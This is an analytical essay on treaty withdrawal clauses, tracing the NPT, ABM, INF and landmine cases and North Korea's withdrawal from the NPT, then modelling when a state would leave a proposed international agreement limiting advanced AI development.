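The American position has shifted. In the 1963 cable, Washington said that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty, but that a right to withdraw generally has to come from the treaty itself. In 2005, the American official Sally Horn told the NPT's members that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev criticise as inconsistent with the earlier position. But Horn also said, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), that the other parties had a right to consider the effects on their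 own security and should make clear that withdrawal would have consequences. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, took a similar view in 2020. Ford reports in the *Fletcher Forum* that Goldschmidt thought it impossible to deny the right to leave but possible to discourage its use.

In 2004, Germany proposed a firmer rule, under which a state could not withdraw while it was violating the treaty or was alleged to be. This would stop a violator from escaping by withdrawing, but if an allegation were enough, any member could block a rival's withdrawal by accusing it. Bunn and Rhinelander record that the meetings reached no consensus on the idea, and the 2005 review conference also ended without agreement on withdrawal. The text of Article X has not changed since 1968.

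### Two American withdrawals

The United States has used the same formula to leave two treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its exit clause required six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events, but did not involve the Security Council. President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He said the treaty made it harder to develop defences against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. According to Finke, he also cited changes in world politics since the collapse of the Soviet Union.

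If each state judges its own reasons for leaving, Bush's were enough to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The case is arguable if the treaty's conditions for withdrawal are binding. His reasons clearly concerned missile defence, but the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier and the missile programmes he feared had grown gradually, so it is hard to say which event was extraordinary.

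Bunn and Rhinelander nonetheless consider the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty lawful. Rhinelander was legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that the ABM Treaty, unlike the NPT, gave the Security Council no part in withdrawal. But both treaties use almost identical words about extraordinary events and supreme interests. If those words ruled out weak reasons in the NPT, they should have done so in the ABM Treaty. The case for outside review therefore rests mostly on the reference to the Security Council, and an AI agreement that copied the formula without naming a reviewer would leave each state to judge its own reasons for leaving.

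The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August. It accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. In 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the limits either. *Article XV*, part of a version of the MIRI draft on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the INF Treaty as a treaty of unlimited duration that one party's withdrawal made ineffective.

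Cheating by another party would justify withdrawal on any reading of the clause, and it was on the Anglo-American list of 1962. In the INF case, the two governments disagreed about how far one missile could fly. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001 and no outside body had the power to settle the question, so a clause listing cheating as a ground for withdrawal would not have resolved the dispute.

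### Clauses that bar exit during a war

Some treaties restrict when a state may leave, whatever its reasons. The landmine convention of 1997 requires six months' notice and a full explanation to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council. It does not require extraordinary events, but if the departing state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

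In 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice, citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. None of them was at war, so the bar on leaving during a war did not apply. Ukraine was at war, so its withdrawal could not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025, it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

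The bar kept Ukraine from withdrawing lawfully but did not make it comply. It also gives states that expect a war a reason to withdraw before the bar applies to them.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, has a similar bar, the supreme-interests formula and a longer notice period. Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it and no member has tried to leave, so the bar is untested.

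In an AI agreement, a ban on withdrawing during a war would be meant to stop a government that was losing from leaving to build decisive military AI, but that government would have a very strong motive to ignore the ban. Armed conflict would also be hard to define. The United States fought armed groups abroad for two decades after 2001, and a clause that counted those conflicts could have kept it from leaving throughout that time. The Senate, which insisted on an exit clause in 1963, would be unlikely to accept such a restriction.

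### Which events would count in an AI agreement

The version of the MIRI draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website repeats the first sentence of Article X(1) word for word, but the departing state would have to notify only the agency that runs the treaty, not the Security Council, and would not have to give its reasons. The draft's main safeguard is that the state must give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. If that worked, the state's reasons would matter little, because leaving would not bring it closer to dangerous AI. If a major power refused to give up its chips, the other members would have to decide how to respond without a written explanation.

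A non-party that is catching up comes closest to the situation the clause's drafters had in mind, which in 1963 was China's expected nuclear tests. Finke describes a state that is far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build the facilities. This plainly relates to the agreement's subject matter. It is harder to say whether another member's supreme interests are in jeopardy when the chips arrive, when training begins or only when the finished system matches the best in the world. The formula's past tense suggests waiting, but a government that feared being overtaken would want to leave at the first sign, and it could do so if each state judges for itself.

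A rival's cheating would also qualify as a reason to leave, but it would raise the same problem of proof as in the INF case. Cheating would be easier to prove under an AI agreement with working inspections than it was under the INF Treaty in 2019, provided that inspectors could follow up accusations.

A safety breakthrough fits the Article X formula badly. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people, that would remove a reason for the limits, but it would not endanger any member. A government might still argue that waiting was slowing its economic growth, or that a rival would exploit the breakthrough first. Experts would probably dispute whether the method worked, and a state that left because it wrongly believed it did would put all the others at risk. A condition for relaxing the limits suits this case much better than withdrawal.

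A change of government does not fit the formula, because elections are routine and unrelated to AI. But it could easily be the real cause of a withdrawal. The new government would decide that facts its predecessor had tolerated jeopardised the country's interests, and would cite those facts rather than the election. President Clinton kept the ABM Treaty while the missile programmes that George W. Bush later cited were under way, and Bush gave notice within a year of taking office.

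### Listed grounds and checked facts

A list of accepted grounds for withdrawal would make it harder for a state to disguise a change of policy. Nigeria proposed a list for the NPT that would have let a state leave if the treaty's aims failed, or if other states refused to join and this upset the regional balance of power. But the list also included any other extraordinary events, which made it almost pointless. Canada objected that such grounds could delay ratification, because governments might wait to see who else joined. An AI agreement that let states leave because some country had not joined would face the same problem.

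Drafters could, however, revive Harriman's time limit. If a state could cite an event only within, say, six months of learning about it, the state could not save an old grievance until leaving became advantageous. The limit might also rush a cautious government into giving notice, although the government could take the notice back if the danger passed.

The Security Council would be a poor choice to review a state's reasons for leaving an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. A conference of members, as in the 1962 draft, would avoid that problem unless its rules also gave them a veto. But giving the conference the power to refuse permission to leave could deter both countries from joining. It might also lead a state that was refused to cheat, since Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves members too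 little sovereignty.

Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events high on preserving sovereignty but low on verifiability and on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the risks of AI have fallen. If no non-party had a realistic chance of catching up, he would recommend having no withdrawal clause. A member would then have no express right to leave if a rival cheated, although the general law on material breach would still give it some remedies.

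A compromise would be to let the state decide whether to leave and let others check the facts. The state would have to name the event it relied on and supply what evidence it could. During the notice period, the agreement's inspectors would report on whether, for example, a non-party had the chips. If the claim were true, the members might change the limits together or act against the country responsible, and the state might withdraw its notice. If it were false, the members would have better grounds for penalties. A determined government could still leave, and some would refuse to share their intelligence. But the MIRI draft would already have its agency supervise a departing state for a year, so requiring reasons and checking them would add little to the burden of joining.

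## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so its case is the only direct test of Article X. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving immediately, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The other members have never agreed on whether or when its membership ended.

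### From accession to the first notice

North Korea had a nuclear programme long before it joined the treaty. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* traces it to the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union began helping the country build a research complex at Nyongbyon (now usually spelled Yongbyon). In 1979, North Korea started building a small reactor there on its own. Such reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing can separate it for use in a bomb.

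North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Its state news agency later said the country had joined to remove the American nuclear threat and to solve its energy problem (KCNA, 2003).

The inspections the treaty requires begin only once a state has concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea's took effect on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined the treaty. By then, the reactor had started up and the country had begun building a large reprocessing plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea has said that it separated plutonium there in 1990.

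Inspections began in May 1992, and by July the inspectors had found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains them. North Korea had declared a single round of reprocessing, in which case the plutonium and the leftover waste should both have matched the declared history of the fuel. Samples showed that they matched neither that history nor each other. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, which might amount to grams or kilograms.

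The agency asked to see two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them, a building under military control, in September 1992 and later learned that it had an underground level they had not seen. North Korea refused to let them return. It said the sites were military and the agency had relied on information from a third party, which it later identified as the United States. In February 1993, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the Board of Governors, which oversees the agency, gave him a month to report back.

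North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March 1993. Its statement blamed Team Spirit, a US-South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and accused IAEA officials of siding with the United States. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied the same day that the safeguards agreement remained in force during the three-month notice period. North Korea still refused to admit the inspectors.

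On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The same day, the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, questioned in a joint statement whether North Korea's reasons were "extraordinary events" related to the treaty. They urged it to retract the announcement (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with the safeguards agreement.

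### The suspended notice and the Agreed Framework

After talks with the United States, North Korea agreed on 11 June 1993 to suspend its withdrawal. According to an IAEA account published by the United Nations, this was one day before the withdrawal notice was due to take effect. North Korea did not revoke the notice, and later claimed on that basis that it needed to wait only one more day to withdraw.

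North Korea let the IAEA keep some seals and cameras working but did not allow the checks that would have resolved the plutonium question. In May 1994, it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how long the fuel had been in use, so they could no longer establish whether earlier fuel had gone to make plutonium. On 10 June, the IAEA's Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea. Three days later, North Korea left the IAEA, which did not end its membership of the NPT or, in the agency's view, its safeguards agreement.

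Former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that month and helped calm the crisis. On 21 October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. According to NTI, an American non-profit, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor and reprocessing plant, and to store the used fuel without reprocessing it. In return, an international consortium would build two reactors less suited to making weapons material, and North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil until they were ready. IAEA inspectors stayed at Nyongbyon to monitor the freeze.

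The freeze lasted eight years, but the original discrepancy remained. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until the consortium was about to deliver key parts of the first reactor. The 2002 schedule put that delivery in mid-2005. The IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration. North Korea refused to discuss that work, so by autumn 2002 the agency could hardly have finished it by then.

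### The collapse and the second announcement

On 16 October 2002, the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. North Korea neither confirmed nor denied this publicly, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The consortium stopped the oil deliveries from December, and North Korea then announced that it was ending the freeze. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment between 22 and 24 December. The inspectors left on its orders on 31 December.

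On 6 January 2003, the Board called on North Korea to cooperate. Four days later, North Korea announced the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). The statement cited President Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil", the threat of a pre-emptive attack, the end of the oil deliveries and alleged bias by the IAEA. It denied any intention to make nuclear weapons and offered to prove this through separate checks with the United States if Washington dropped its hostile policy.

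The response was slow. The IAEA's Board voted 31 to 0 on 12 February, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to refer the matter to the Security Council. A week later, the Council passed the IAEA's report to its own experts. A diplomat suggested to Reuters that the members had not faced such a case before. RFE/RL reported that the United States wanted a statement condemning the withdrawal, but China and Russia feared that a statement would escalate the crisis. On 9 April, the Council expressed its concern and said it would keep following events.

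In September 2005, North Korea agreed in talks with five other governments to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. It announced a nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT. Inspectors came back in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but left permanently in April 2009. CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) counts six nuclear tests since the withdrawal and reports that the country is believed to have dozens of warheads.

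### The disputed end of its membership

North Korea's claim to have left the treaty on 11 January 2003 depends on counting the days that had passed under its first notice. It announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, when one day of the required three-month notice period remained. In its view, the notice stayed pending for almost ten years, and the withdrawal needed only that last day to take effect once the suspension ended.

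North Korea's argument that it had only suspended its 1993 notice, and so needed just one more day in 2003, has some merit. The United States had agreed to a joint statement that described the withdrawal as suspended, and other members already knew that North Korea might leave. But a notice period also gives members time to respond to a state's reasons, and some of North Korea's reasons in 2003 were new because they concerned the George W. Bush administration. The Vienna Convention also has a rule for revoking a notice but none for pausing one. If pausing were allowed, any member could give notice, stop on the last day and keep a permanent right to leave overnight. The IAEA's director general in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the "unique status" that North Korea claimed under the treaty "legally untenable".

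Bunn and Timerbaev also point out that North Korea gave no new three-month notice in 2003. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thinks this does not necessarily make the withdrawal invalid, because Article X words the notice as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. The withdrawal might then have taken effect after three months, on 10 April 2003, or even at once. If it took effect at once, states harmed by the short notice could in theory claim reparation.

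It is also disputed whether North Korea's stated reasons justified withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that one of many military exercises, or the alleged bias of inspectors, could have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. Kirgis leaves that decision to the withdrawing state, though he thinks general international law may require it to act in good faith. If each state judges for itself, the American threat is enough, since it concerned nuclear weapons. The complaint about the IAEA is much weaker, because if a demand for an inspection could count as an extraordinary event, any member that inspectors suspected would have a reason to leave.

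The table below shows what follows from each view.

| View of the withdrawal | Membership ended | Did the 2006 test break the NPT? |
|---|---|---|
| The days served in 1993 count | 11 January 2003 | No |
| A new three-month period began with the second announcement | 10 April 2003 | No |
| The notice or the reasons were invalid | Never | Yes |

Under every interpretation, North Korea was still a member of the treaty when it cut the seals and expelled the inspectors, so those acts were breaches. Hiroshima for Peace quotes an American finding that the country was violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal. That finding therefore does not depend on whether the withdrawal was valid.

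The other governments left North Korea's status under the treaty unresolved. In 1993, the depositaries jointly challenged its reasons for withdrawing, but after 2003 neither they, the members as a whole nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on whether it was still a party. The IAEA says it cannot decide the matter because it is not a party to the NPT. The issue was still before the 2010 review conference, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), and it came up again at the 2026 conference, when the United States and other countries questioned North Korea's claim to be a nuclear-armed state. North Korea's UN envoy replied that it would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever", Euronews (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea.

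Finke's paper on AI agreements gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. The paper also overstates the United Nations' position in claiming that it does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. According to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, the Secretary-General's spokesman regretted the announcement in 2003 and urged North Korea to reconsider. The spokesman did not call it invalid, whereas the Secretary-General had flatly rejected North Korea's 1997 attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

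Resolution 1718 does not settle the matter either. Its demand that North Korea "return" to the treaty suggests that the country had left. It also requires North Korea to observe the "obligations applicable to parties", a phrase that fits whether or not the country is a party. The UN's regional disarmament centre, UNRCPD, lists a withdrawal dated 10 April 2003 on its web page *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*. A website entry is weak legal evidence, but this one would be odd if the UN had rejected the withdrawal. Many members dispute the withdrawal, and the UN has taken no clear position.

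### What leaving changed

North Korea acquired most of what it needed for a bomb while it was a member of the treaty. It had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant, an unknown quantity of separated plutonium and about 8,000 used fuel rods unloaded in 1994. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said it might already have one or two weapons, though South Korea's prime minister said nobody had confirmed this. Governments agreed that North Korea could have enough plutonium for weapons within months if it reprocessed the rods.

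The withdrawal itself therefore changed little in practice. The inspectors had been gone for ten days when North Korea announced it. When a journalist asked that day what difference leaving the treaty would make, the State Department spokesman called the move provocative and isolating but named no practical effect. The White House described the withdrawal as secondary to North Korea's earlier admission that it was violating the treaty.

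Withdrawal did let North Korea argue that its safeguards agreement had lapsed along with its membership, and that building a bomb would no longer break a promise. The argument did not stop the Board from reporting North Korea to the Security Council a month later. It may have helped with governments that were reluctant to act, but China and Russia based their objections in April 2003 on the risk of escalation and the need for direct talks, not on the legal status of the withdrawal.

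The harm North Korea suffered from withdrawing is harder to identify. It lost its fuel oil and eventually the promised reactors, but the oil had stopped before the withdrawal, because of the alleged enrichment programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test, three years and nine months after North Korea announced its withdrawal. In between, other governments offered it aid and security guarantees. Very little of the damage resulted from leaving the treaty itself, and a government that was already poor and isolated had little reputation left to lose. The sanctions resolution followed the test within five days, and a test by a treaty member would surely have provoked at least as strong a reaction, so there is little reason to think the withdrawal made the sanctions easier to agree on.

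### Whether the clause or its enforcement failed

Critics of the exit clause can point out that it offered a lawful way out to a state that inspectors had already caught. Article X did not require North Korea to resolve the plutonium discrepancy first, or to give up anything it had built as a member. The clause also made announcing withdrawal useful in bargaining. In 1993, the notice set a deadline, the United States negotiated as it approached, and North Korea ended up with an offer of two reactors.

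The same deadline also helped the United States, so 2003 alone is not a fair test of the clause. Three months gave American diplomats time to persuade North Korea to stay, and the talks that followed led to a freeze that kept the reactor idle until the end of 2002. If withdrawal had taken effect at once, North Korea might have resumed plutonium production in the spring of 1993.

The opposing view is that verification and enforcement failed. Inspectors arrived only after North Korea had run its reactor for six years and separated its first plutonium. They found the discrepancy about two months after gaining access, but they could not compel anyone to open a building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the IAEA can only report violations, and that sanctions or military action are up to the Security Council. The Council had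 the IAEA's finding of non-compliance for almost ten years before North Korea left, and it imposed no penalty for it in that time.

This second explanation fits the order of events better. The decisive breaches came before the withdrawal, and the Council acted only after an explosion that nobody could dispute. The legal status of the withdrawal was still unclear when the Council acted, so legal uncertainty cannot have been what held it back earlier. The withdrawal clause did have one defect, which was that nobody had the authority to decide whether a notice was valid.

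Under a rule like the one Germany proposed in 2004, a state could not leave the treaty while violating it. Given the Board's 1993 finding, such a rule would have made North Korea's second withdrawal announcement void, and the 2006 test would clearly have broken the treaty. But North Korea had already broken its safeguards obligations while admitting it was bound by them, so another rule probably would not have stopped it.

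A longer notice period would not have helped in 2003, because North Korea ignored the existing one. It might have helped in 1993, when a year's notice would have given the negotiators more time, and they might not have had to accept a suspension on the eve of the deadline. A rule that a state can revoke a notice but cannot pause it would have ruled out North Korea's later argument that it owed only one more day's notice, with almost no downside for anyone. However, North Korea might have refused to revoke its notice outright, and the ambiguous word "suspend" may have been necessary to keep it in the treaty at all.

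If the NPT had contained no exit clause, North Korea would probably have stayed a member on paper and built the bomb anyway. This is a guess, since outsiders understand the government's decisions poorly, but if the IAEA's suspicions were right, North Korea had begun hiding plutonium work before it first mentioned withdrawal.

### What carries over to an AI agreement

North Korea kept everything it had made as a member of the treaty, and a state leaving an AI agreement would probably keep its chips and model weights. The spent fuel at Nyongbyon sat under seal for eight years and became available again as soon as someone cut the seals. A state could take back chips in a monitored data centre the same way and use them sooner. Fuel rods need months of reprocessing before anyone can make a weapon from them, while engineers can start training on chips as soon as they have the data and software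 ready.

A slow outside response would matter much more under an AI agreement. The Security Council expressed concern 89 days after North Korea announced its withdrawal. In 89 days, 100,000 H100 chips working at a third of their full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 260 times the limit on new training runs in the MIRI draft. An organisation that took as long as the Council did in 2003 might not discuss a withdrawal until the forbidden model was finished.

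The six-year gap before inspections could recur in an AI agreement too. If states could join first and settle the inspection terms later, they would have time to train models or hide chips. Drafters could avoid this by making a working inspection system a condition of membership. They could also withhold the agreement's benefits until a state's declarations had passed a first check, whereas the Agreed Framework put off full compliance until the first reactor was well under way.

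The IAEA could tell in 1992 that North Korea's declared plutonium history was wrong because plutonium and its waste carry a chemical record of how they were made. A finished AI training run leaves electricity bills and computer logs, but a government could falsify or delete much of this evidence. Checking what a state did before inspectors arrived would therefore probably be harder for AI than it was at Nyongbyon, which is another reason to have inspectors in place from the start.

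The biggest difference between the NPT and an AI agreement is who might leave. North Korea was a weak country trying to acquire a weapon that five members already held lawfully, and its departure left most of their military advantage intact. The treaty survived with about 190 parties. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, it would be a leading power trying to get ahead of everyone else, and the remaining members could not count on having more powerful AI. The other would then have good reason to leave too.

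A leading power also has more to lose by withdrawing than North Korea did. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputation, which matters most to states that expect to keep trading. North Korea had little reputation to protect. The United States and China depend on trade and on allies or partners, so the prospect of losing them might restrain either government in a way that it never restrained Pyongyang. But those partners also depend on the United States and China, and would lose far more by punishing either one than by cutting off North Korea.

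The closer parallel is with a smaller member, such as a middle power that has a stock of advanced chips and feels threatened by a stronger neighbour. It might want powerful AI for protection, as North Korea said it wanted relief from the American threat. The leading powers would have the means and the motive to stop it, but they would have to agree on what to do before the training run ended. In 2003 they did not agree even to condemn North Korea's withdrawal.

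## Why leaving becomes more tempting as a state nears frontier capability

States decide whether to join an agreement based on their prospects at the time, and those prospects can change while the terms stay the same. A member of an AI agreement may build data centres for permitted uses, train more engineers or find a better method, until it has a real chance of reaching decisive capability before anyone can stop it. Decisive capability means AI powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance over other states. Terms that seemed fair at signing would then keep that state from an enormous gain, and the exit clause would let it leave lawfully.

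### A model of the decision to leave

Let S be the value to a member of staying in the agreement. If the member leaves, it bears the exit cost C and tries to reach decisive capability first. It succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth W. If it fails, the other members have resumed development too, and it ends up in a renewed race worth R. Leaving is therefore worth *p*W + (1 − *p*)R − C, which exceeds S when

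*p* > (S − R + C) / (W − R)

Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a state, leaving and winning the race is worth 40, and leaving and losing is worth 4, with a penalty of 2 for leaving in either case. The state does better by leaving if its chance of winning is above 8/36, or about 22 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, leaving is worth only 5.6 on average, so the state stays. At 40 per cent, leaving is worth 16.4, and the penalty would have to rise from 2 to 8.4 to keep the state in.

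These values are invented, but leaving becomes more attractive as *p* rises for any values where winning is worth more than a renewed race. Here each extra ten percentage points of *p* add 3.6 to the value of leaving, so an exit cost that was high enough at signing may later be too low. Unlike the state in the earlier example about joining, which left because the treaty had turned out badly for it, this state leaves while the agreement is working as intended.

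In the model, a state bears the exit cost whether it wins or loses. That is doubtful, because other countries could hardly enforce sanctions against a state with decisive AI. The table shows the exit cost needed to deter a state from leaving if it bears the cost either way and if it bears the cost only when it loses, with the other values unchanged.

| Chance of winning | Exit cost needed if a winner also bears it | Exit cost needed if a winner escapes it |
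|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 8.4 | 14 |
| 60% | 15.6 | 39 |
| 80% | 22.8 | 114 |

Penalties that take effect after the race is over are therefore least effective against the states most likely to win it. A penalty that takes effect before a state can win, such as the loss of its chips, does not have this weakness.

The value of staying also depends on what a member expects the others to do. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival will leave first, and that being caught with its own work halted would be worth −10 to it. Staying is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the threshold for leaving falls from 22 to 11 per cent. A state may therefore leave an agreement it would prefer to keep, because it doubts that the others will keep it.

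*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model with two blocs to compare possible agreements. It treats an agreement as more stable if the first state to defect gains only a small increase in its chance of winning, and if the agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, since a defector loses that protection when the race restarts. In the example above, if renewed racing were worth 0 instead of 4, the threshold for leaving would rise from 22 to 30 per cent.

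### How a halt can weaken over time

A state's chance of winning can rise even if every state complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and total computing power doubles every six months. The follower stays the same distance behind the leader's frozen frontier, but with more chips it could close that gap faster if it cheated.

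At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That is twice its lag, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this contribution falls toward zero as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months.

Gan defines the response window as the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. As the window shrinks, members must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until one member's monitoring costs exceed its gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends voluntary cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes voluntary cooperation impossible from the start. Verified safety research by both sides extends cooperation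 to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and breakout less attractive.

Gan's inputs are illustrative and the results are sensitive to them, so the dates deserve little weight, but the mechanism is more convincing. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has proposed a scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. In Gan's baseline, deterrence would fail more than three years before that pause ended. The MIRI draft could face the same problem, because members' stocks might keep growing even though it tracks and monitors newly made chips. Gan studies secret breach, but a larger stock of chips would help a state that left openly just as much.

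An older economic model suggests that drafters should tolerate some risk of departure. In *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2019), two countries choose how much weight to give each other's welfare when setting policy. Later they learn how costly this is at home, and either may leave. The possibility of exit makes it best to cooperate less closely from the start, but never so loosely that the risk of exit disappears.

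This advice fits trade better than AI. When a trade pact breaks down, its members lose some trade but can negotiate another pact, whereas a state that left an AI agreement and gained decisive capability might not let anyone negotiate again. Looser cooperation could also make leaving more tempting. A higher cap on training and fewer controls on chips would make membership less burdensome but bring every member closer to decisive capability.

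### When leaders doubt that anyone could control the result

The temptation to leave depends on the belief that winning would be good for the winner. Scher and colleagues reject that belief because they think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system's aims match those of people) before they build superintelligence. They cite Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. If a government agrees, it will see W, the value of winning, as hugely negative, and a better chance of winning will make leaving less attractive. The agreement would then need little enforcement against that government.

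Few leaders are likely to be so certain. Suppose a state values a controlled win at 40 and a loss of control at −100, and has a 40 per cent chance of winning. With the other values as before, leaving is the better choice if the resulting chance of losing control is below about 11 per cent. If the state values a loss of control at −1,000, the limit drops to about 1.5 per cent.

Expert estimates fall on both sides of such limits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Two governments could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, and if either left, that might be enough to restart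 the race.

The coalition Scher and colleagues envision would be very concerned about superintelligence, so an early exit is unlikely. But that concern can fade during a successful halt, because the halt prevents the accidents that might renew it. Successful safety research would have a similar effect. If research during the halt cut the estimated chance of losing control from 20 to 5 per cent, W in the example would rise from 12 to 33, and a state that had been content to stay would want to leave. A relaxation condition would remedy this too.

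Researchers have modeled this disagreement with several games. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out disasters caused by AI, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that omission.

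*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns each state a payoff of 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These payoffs create a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and would race only out of fear that the other will. If each state got 1 when both raced, a state should hold back whenever it thought the other was at least one-third likely to do the same.

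*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose to pause or to race. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how much harm losing control would do. If the harm is low, both states race. If it is higher, each will pause provided it trusts the other to pause, and if it is higher still, pausing is best for both. A stable pause becomes possible at a lower level of harm if the winner would gain less, or if there is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

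The payoffs, which nobody can measure, matter more in this dispute than the mathematics. If leaders see a trust dilemma, inspections can hold the agreement together by reassuring them that other states are complying. That reassurance will not help if they see a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knows its rival has stopped has even more reason to go ahead.

### The leader and the follower

The United States leads in frontier AI and China follows, probably closely. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan also puts the follower six months behind, using a figure from the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. Scher and colleagues rely on published comparisons of AI models, while the AI Futures Project's figure is a judgement, so the agreement between the two estimates adds little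 certainty. Secret projects, if any exist, could make the true gap larger or smaller.

Whether the leader or the follower has more reason to leave depends on what staying is worth to each. In the simple model, if the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the follower 20 per cent, leaving is worth 23.6 to the leader and 9.2 to the follower. If staying is worth 10 to both, only the leader leaves. But staying is probably worth more to the leader, because a halt preserves its advantage and keeps the follower in second place. If staying were worth 24 to the leader and 7 to the follower, only the follower would leave.

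Roussel and colleagues find a similar reversal in part of their model. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to remain ahead, while the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious rival. When the two are almost level and the cost of losing control is not extreme, both race. The United States and China may be close enough for this to matter, but the gap in the model combines computing power, research progress and economic size, so it can't be converted into a lead in months.

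A follower with more chips is also harder to deter. In Gan's example, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Letting China match American computing power without changing the agreement's other terms would be fairer, but it would also give the United States less time to respond.

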